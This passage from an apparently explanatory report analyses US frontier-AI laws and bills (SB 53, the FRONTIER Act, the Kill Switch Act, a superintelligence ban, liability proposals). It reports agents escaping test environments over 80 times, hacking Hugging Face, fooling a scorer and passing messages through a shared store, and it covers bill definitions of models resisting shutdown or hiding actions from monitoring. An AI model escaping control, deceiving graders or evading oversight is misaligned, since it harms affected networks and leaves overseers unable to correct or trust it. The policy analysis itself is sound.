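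| European Union | 8 March, to the AI Office | 5 March, if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Information requests, testing, restriction or withdrawal; fines up to €60 million |

The 24-hour rule in the two states has a gap because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If the model had instead shut down a hospital's computers, leaving patients in danger but so far unharmed, Larkspur would again be arguing about whether the altered records made the event a critical safety incident. The statute's most urgent duty could therefore depend, oddly, on whether the model had also tampered with a log, although any sensible company would call the hospital anyway.

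The fines in the table are for breaches, and an escape isn't itself a breach, so Larkspur could pay nothing if it reported on time everywhere. But if its safety plan had promised that no model would be tested with a route to the internet, California could fine it for breaking that promise. If the plan had promised only "appropriate" isolation, the attorney general would have to prove that the isolation was inappropriate. Neither state's act would let officials make Larkspur stop testing in the meantime. The Commission could require Larkspur to reduce the risk, and could restrict the version already on sale if it had the same flaw.

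### Enforcement so far

California had little in place to administer and enforce SB 53 when the law took effect. According to Mondaq, OES still had no official reporting system in February 2026 and was directing companies to a contact address. Hirst and Hossain reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its safety plan called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".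 OpenAI had stated in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it did not believe the model had.

The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. A court can settle such a question, but a company that writes an unclear promise and later publishes a lenient reading of it is in a better position than one that wrote plainly. The good-faith exemption for statements adds to this advantage, because a company can more easily claim that it honestly misunderstood a vague plan.

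California said that the Hugging Face break-in in July did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Officials therefore did not adopt the reading of the law that would treat the agents' attempts to fool a scorer as deceiving their developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

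Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about the break-in and other incidents. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

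The complaint puts the number of times that OpenAI's agents escaped its control in testing at more than 80, a count that came from the company itself. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, a company can apparently lose control of its agents many times without reaching the threshold for an incident report.

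The suit's two claims rest on older laws. One bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single breach of SB 53. But the older laws do not require 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and unlike SB 53, they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits.

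OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a company spokesman as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the state wins, general law will have done more about this incident than SB 53, the statute written for frontier AI. A loss would strengthen the case for amending SB 53.

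New York has had nothing to enforce yet, but its attorney general announced a unit dedicated to AI on 17 November. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would treat a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers.

### Developers set their own limits

The main weakness of these laws is that the developer decides how much risk is too much. For example, three companies might each have a model that lets 40% of novices complete a dangerous task. The first has promised not to release a model above 20%, the second has set its limit at 60%, and the third has promised to "weigh the results carefully". If all three release their models, only the first has clearly broken SB 53, although its plan was the most cautious. This gives companies a reason to promise less.

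Outside assessments suggest that many of the plans are incomplete. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A plan that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Few plans quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified what would make it pause development. The grades measure what the companies wrote, and their actual practices may be better or worse. The assessment came out just before SB 53 took effect, and companies have had reason to revise their plans since.

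The Code of Practice deals with part of the problem. A company that has signed it must set measurable criteria and a safety margin, so a promise to weigh results carefully is unlikely to be enough. The company still chooses the numbers, but it has to justify them to an office that can order changes.

Defenders reply that legislators could not have chosen better limits themselves. Nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a real danger, and fixed limits quickly become outdated. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare a published plan with what the developer does, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company must also follow the plan until it openly changes it. California's legislators wrote in their findings, reproduced by AGORA, that they wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Alex Bores, who sponsored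 the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said it would prepare the way for further disclosure and legislation.

This answer is good on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, where the science is unsettled, but much less convincing on basic requirements. Legislators can require a company to report any escape from a test environment, or set a minimum standard for monitoring agents that can hack, without a theory of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in exposed basic failures of this kind, which a better capability threshold would not have fixed.

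Under SB 53, the state learns about a model mostly from the company that made it, though whistleblowers and members of the public can also report concerns. Wiener's 2024 bill provided for outside audits, but SB 53 dropped them. In February 2026 he predicted that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has already included outside audits in its own law.

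## How would independent audits and emergency orders work?

Of the three states with a law on frontier AI, only Illinois requires outside audits. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. Tam describes them in *United States* as compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the plan is good enough.

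Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, promises in its plan to run each agent under test on a separate virtual machine. It does so every time and keeps good records, so a compliance auditor would pass it. An adequacy auditor might discover that the agents can still exchange messages through a shared software store, as OpenAI's agents did, and conclude that the plan is inadequate. Compliance is easier to audit because the auditor mostly compares a company's records with its promises. An adequacy audit requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

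The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require both independent audits and emergency orders. As filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill divides the auditing between two kinds of auditor.

### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check its compliance. The auditor would not need a licence but would have to show relevant competence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its plan, explain any serious departures, and assess whether the senior staff in charge of the plan had real authority. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

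Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge adequacy. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and measures, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

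The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have unacceptable safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to make, so IVOs would have good reason to document the problems they find.

The IVO could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that plan. If the IVO later learned something that undermined an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a supplementary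 report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether the IVO's results could be reproduced.

A developer that refused access or failed to respond could owe up to $1 million a day. IAPP's *A View from DC* contrasts the daily penalties in the June draft of the bill with the capped penalties in the state laws. But the list of punishable breaches doesn't include ignoring the IVO's advice. A developer could reply on time that it intended to do very little, and even if the IVO called this inadequate, the developer wouldn't have broken the rules on assessments.

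The under secretary might be able to close this gap. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though the phrase could refer to auditors rather than developers. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety plans, and developers would have to follow their plans. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. The bill's main remedy for an unsafe model is an order that the commerce secretary can issue only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

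### Incident reports

Frontier developers of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours. If the incident put people at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an internet forum.

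The 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This standard is stricter than California's, which uses "discover" without defining it, because a court could decide that the engineer who first noticed something odd already had enough facts, even if managers worked out the cause much later.

Most of the reporting categories require no injury, and the bill does not define "loss of control". So each of the more than 80 episodes that OpenAI described to California's attorney general might have needed a report, assuming the models were above the compute threshold. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer and could miss a serious one among many minor ones. A short definition that excluded trivial failures would help, without bringing back the requirement of an injury.

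### What the commerce secretary could order

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover every frontier developer, and the secretary would not have to wait for an IVO to report the risk. A narrow order might disable one feature, exclude some customers or allow the model to run only with a particular safeguard.

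The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so read literally, the definition requires only that the risk exist now, even if the harm is far off. The secretary could argue that any model with such a risk qualifies as soon as it starts running. A judge might give the word "imminent" more weight, but Congress would do better to clarify the definition, because so much of the secretary's power depends on it.

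Emergency orders come in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding based on current facts.

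If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase either. In federal contracting, where agencies use the same phrase when they suspend suppliers, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil trial. A low standard is defensible for a 45-day pause because an attack could happen while officials wait for proof. It is harder to defend for a final order that the secretary can keep renewing, but the bill sets no higher standard for final orders.

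### From a finding to a court case

Larkspur has grown and is now a very large developer, because over the past three years it has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Its IVO, an invented organisation called Tern, tests an agent that Larkspur sells for repairing software. Tern finds that a few misleading instructions will make the agent break into hospital networks and work there unsupervised for hours, and that Larkspur's monitoring does not detect this. Tern concludes that an attack could easily kill more than 50 people and that the risk is imminent.

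| Day | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tern reaches its conclusion | None |
| 3 | Tern refers the matter to the commerce secretary | 72 hours |
| 5 | After hearing Larkspur's objections, the secretary serves a provisional order cutting the agent off from the internet | None |
| 15 | Larkspur applies for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 45 | The secretary upholds the order after the hearing | 30 days after the application |
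| 49 | The secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on day 50 |
| 52 | Larkspur sues in the federal district court in Washington, DC | None |
| 62 | The court sets a schedule | 10 days after filing |
| 139 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

Larkspur must obey the order from day 5. If it then left the agent connected for ten days, it could owe $100 million, because the maximum penalty is $10 million per violation and each day counts as a separate violation. An executive who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

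No court could review the provisional order before day 49 unless Larkspur claimed that the statute itself was unconstitutional. Until then, Larkspur could appeal only to the secretary who issued the order or to a hearing officer the secretary chose. A leading model typically keeps its lead for slightly longer than those 44 days, so a mistaken order could do lasting commercial damage before a judge reviewed it. The drafters evidently preferred this risk to letting a judge lift the suspension before anyone had properly examined the danger.

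In court, Larkspur would have to show that the final order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would examine whether the secretary considered the important evidence and gave a rational explanation, rather than decide for themselves whether the agent is dangerous. Larkspur would have a strong case if it had proved at the hearing that Tern tested the agent without the safeguards customers get, and the secretary had ignored this. But it would probably lose, even before a sceptical judge, if the secretary had explained why the safeguards made no difference.

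Suing does not pause the order, and although the court must move quickly, it has no deadline for a ruling. Larkspur might get its agent back sooner by repairing it. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must rescind it once Larkspur meets them. The secretary must also respond within 14 days to a request to lift the order.

The order would also cover modified versions of the agent and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Larkspur could not distil the same abilities into a new product. The order would bind Larkspur, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

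In return, developers would gain procedural protections. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company would be entitled to reasons and a hearing. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. An administration that wanted to avoid the Act's requirements could still claim to be acting on some other ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

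### Who pays the auditor?

Outside auditing has unusually wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, named it among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates favour, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The first disagreement is over who pays the auditors. If companies choose and pay their own, a strict auditor may lose the contract. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a conference on 1 December that his colleagues were considering how to prevent this.

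The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the rules on IVOs' independence to the under secretary, who must address conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. But the bill has no rule against dismissing an IVO, so unless the under secretary wrote one, a developer could replace a strict IVO with a lenient one. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, and an IVO might depend on one of them for most of its income. Such an IVO seems unlikely to be financially independent of the industry. A stronger remedy would be for the under secretary to assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a common fund financed by developers' fees.

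The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would enter a business in which one error could lead to billion-dollar claims. But this protection is so broad that a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence.

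In California's 2025–26 session, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not stop developers from hiring them. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certificates voluntarily, but it would also have made lenient certifiers more valuable to them.

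### Finding people who can do it

Many of the people who can judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and strict independence rules make it harder for auditors to hire them. Auditing also takes a lot of labour, as METR found when it investigated a single incident at OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, such as testing a model's knowledge of viruses, as long as the IVO takes responsibility for the result. Very large developers don't have to retain an IVO until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The under secretary has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, and if that takes the full time, the duty could hardly begin within eighteen months of enactment. It would never begin if no organisation qualified. If only one did, the year would still start for every very large developer, and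 they might all have to compete for the same auditor.

### What level of risk is acceptable?

An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model might be expected to save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research. If it also brings a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 10 lives a year and the model passes. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of such an attack well enough to tell those two cases apart.

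This test allows a more useful product to carry more risk, and the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its uses. The test also does not account for who bears the risk. The developer collects the revenue, while the people killed in an attack may never have used the model.

The bill lets each IVO propose its own measures, subject to the under secretary's approval and to minimum requirements for assessments. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But they could also compete to be lenient, and the under secretary would need capable staff to notice. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the conference in December that legislators must first define what an audit measures, and suggested using established standards bodies. The need for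 a definition is a good reason to start with compliance audits and basic security, where auditors have something definite to check. The case for postponing adequacy audits altogether is weaker, because an IVO could spot a badly isolated test environment without calculating the odds of a catastrophe.

### Secret weights and classified tests

A thorough audit exposes material that thieves and rivals would want. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make compliance auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The developer's restrictions on IVOs would have to be reasonable and narrow, and an IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on what the IVO saw. The public would get a redacted version. Federal or participating state officials who thought the redactions excessive could ask the under secretary to review them.

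The National Security Agency's test of hacking ability is classified, and the bill doesn't give IVO staff security clearances or access to the test's results. An IVO could therefore approve a model that the agency already knew to be dangerous. The under secretary could order another assessment but might not be able to explain why. Emergency hearings raise a related problem because the secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order, with no stated exception for classified evidence.

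### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

An accord can start much sooner than a licensing system, and it may help auditors gain experience before a law requires audits. But a signatory could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law. The promise would be stronger if the company also wrote it into its published safety plan, because California can fine a large developer for departing from that plan. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, reports that Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge,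 a consumer group, wanted binding rules covering models during development, before deployment and after it.

### Trahan's November revision

Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The new version would broaden the duty to report incidents. It would also require disclosures and audits from developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building new models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay these details from Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and note that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

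The July text already covers some AI-led research. Large developers would have to send the under secretary summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and IVOs would assess the same risks at very large developers. But a company that considered the risk small could write a short summary and leave out how much of its research the models were doing. A separate duty to disclose AI-led research would give officials that information before anyone had identified a danger.

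Auditing it would be harder because the amount of code a model writes doesn't show how much control people have kept. A model might write nearly all the code for its successor while people still choose the experiments and check the results, or it might write half the code and choose the experiments too. Counting lines of code would rank the first case as more automated, although people have given up more control in the second. The bill text will have to specify which decisions count and whether the new audits apply only to companies that already need an IVO.

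## What would shutdown rules, bans and liability add?

The FRONTIER Act combines audits, incident reports and emergency orders in a single bill. Most other federal proposals from 2026 rely on one main mechanism, and few appeared as finished bills.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Form and date | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | House bill, 23 July | Shutting down a model |
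| SAFE AI Act | Warner | Part of a policy framework, July | Government testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Summary, 3 September; introduced later that month | A ban and a pause |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | No text by 14 September | A duty of care, and blocking releases |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Announced 1 October | Liability for hacking |
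| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Draft, 7 October | Lawsuits by victims |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell | Policy framework, 7 October | Incident reports |

### A switch to turn a model off

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the cybersecurity agency CISA. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These could save lives if, for example, a hospital depends on the model.

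The bill covers a company that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, to develop. As computing gets cheaper, models of a given size could fall below the $100 million threshold. But the homeland security secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could tighten them, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets an official only raise its thresholds.

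The secretary could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

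The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text, officials could use that power only after an incident. Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, sold an agent that would break into hospital networks if someone gave it misleading instructions. An auditor's test would be enough for the commerce secretary to restrict the agent under the FRONTIER Act, but not for officials to act under the Kill Switch Act.

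Officials would not have to wait for an injury. If the agent entered a hospital's network on its own while working for a customer, the secretary could order a shutdown that day. It is less clear whether the secretary could do so if a criminal sent the agent there. The bill doesn't define "operator", and if the criminal counts as one, the agent was doing what its operator intended. Officials might then have to show 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill therefore deals with loss of control better than with misuse, and it would probably apply to a biological or chemical attack only after people had died.

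The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were taking part in an evaluation. The government could argue that they left the test when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". Adding a clause that covers escapes from a test would settle the question.

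A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no standard of evidence. The penalty for disobeying an order could be up to $20 million a day.

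The main weakness of a kill switch is that it works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop copies of weights that people had downloaded. The bill has no clause on such copies. It mentions how a company makes its weights available only as one factor for the secretary to consider when updating the definitions. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases its case for urgency on models whose weights stay with the developer, arguing that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies. A switch would work on those models unless they had copied their own weights to an outside machine.

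Lieu disagrees with critics who think the government already has enough power. He calls the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June a blunt trade instrument that left officials no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would give them intermediate steps. But Congress could not simply pass it alongside the FRONTIER Act, because that act would make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

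### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop companies from building systems that people might be unable to switch off. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

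The sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for it as unclear. The sponsors introduced the bill in both houses later in September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Their summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Whether a system qualifies depends on which humans a court compares it with. Today's frontier models arguably qualify when compared with an average adult, since they write software and answer medical questions better than most people. They do not qualify when compared with the best specialist in every field. The word "superintelligence"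 suggests the higher standard, but "match" suggests the lower one.

The second definition covers a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". It is narrower, but nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets it.

Crowell & Moring report more specific criteria in the bill, including whether a model can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to stop it. Testers could check each criterion separately, but whether the bill bans a model depends on how many it must meet. In British government tests, models have already taken over protected networks, so if one criterion is enough, the bill would ban models that companies already sell. If a model must meet them all, a developer could lawfully build a very dangerous one that failed to meet just one of them.

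A more immediate problem is that the length of the pause depends on politics. If Congress took two years to fund the agency, or the Senate refused to confirm its head, development would stay paused. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline and doesn't define "advanced".

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, plans a narrower one, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. This avoids comparing models with humans, although officials would still have to decide how much of the research a model must do by itself to fall under the ban.

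The strongest argument against an American pause is that developers elsewhere could keep working. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that many Republicans emphasise competition with China. Sanders and Casar answer that the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. That is a good answer to the companies, but the answer to the worry about China is weaker because an agreement could take years and the pause would begin at once.

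The ban is aimed at loss of control. The pause would also stop American developers from producing models that are better than today's at hacking or helping with weapons.

### A duty of care

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. The negotiators were revising a 2023 bill by Thune and Klobuchar, according to WLRN. They had published no text by 14 September. On 18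 November Crowell & Moring left the new bill out of a list of frontier-model proposals for the next Congress, which suggests it was still only a draft.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. American judges often decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a monitoring system costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $3 billion attack from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million a year, so a developer that refused to buy the system would probably be careless.

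A duty of care would fix a weakness in California's SB 53, which mainly holds a developer to its own promises. A court would compare the developer with a reasonable company, so a vague safety plan would give little protection. The standard would also become stricter as better safeguards appeared, without a new law.

But nobody knows whether the chance of an attack is 2% or 0.02%, and the answer can decide the case. A developer might not learn what "reasonable" meant until it lost in court, years after releasing its model. Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. That would give companies some guidance before a case arises, as well as some evidence for courts to use if one does. In September, the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the tests.

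Proposals to let the government block a release differ on when a judge gets involved. Under the Senate terms, the government could act first and the company could then sue. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent and a judge approved first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval first makes it harder for an administration to use the power against a company it dislikes. But it is riskier for downloadable models, because a developer could post the weights before the judge ruled.

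Cruz has said the talks deal with biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill covers only those, it will leave out cyberattacks and loss of control, for which the evidence is much stronger.

Two other Senate Democrats have published frameworks that would give officials more information. Mark Warner's includes the SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing and verification of models. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban could make it harder to modify downloaded models so that they stop refusing harmful requests, but security researchers use similar tools to find faults, so lawmakers would need to define the prohibited software carefully.

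*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her framework on 7 October. It would require developers to report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Officials could therefore learn of a model's hacking ability before it caused harm, which the state laws' incident reports do not ensure.

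### Making companies pay

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits AI agents badly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the published accounts would read like a confession if they described OpenAI's employees instead of its agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would still not bring a charge under the present law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju is more optimistic about such a case, because he argues that after several incidents companies can no longer claim ignorance of what their agents might do.

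Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to one provision of the law that punishes reckless damage and another that lets victims sue. The recklessness standard may not help much, because it applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still show that the intrusion was intentional.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

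Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Companies can already shift some of the cost by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That clause cannot bind an outsider whose network the agent breaks into, so outsiders need a clear right to sue the developer.

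Liability deters by making companies pay for the harm they cause other people. If Larkspur had to pay for the whole $3 billion attack, the $20 million monitoring system would save it an expected $30 million, so it would have a financial reason to buy the system even if no regulator asked. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley similarly predicted that companies facing liability would focus more on how they train their agents.

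This reasoning fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose Larkspur has $10 billion in assets and no insurance. The table shows the most it would be worth spending each year on a safeguard that lowers the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point.

| Damage from the attack | Worth spending, counting all the harm | Worth spending, counting only what Larkspur could pay |
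|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

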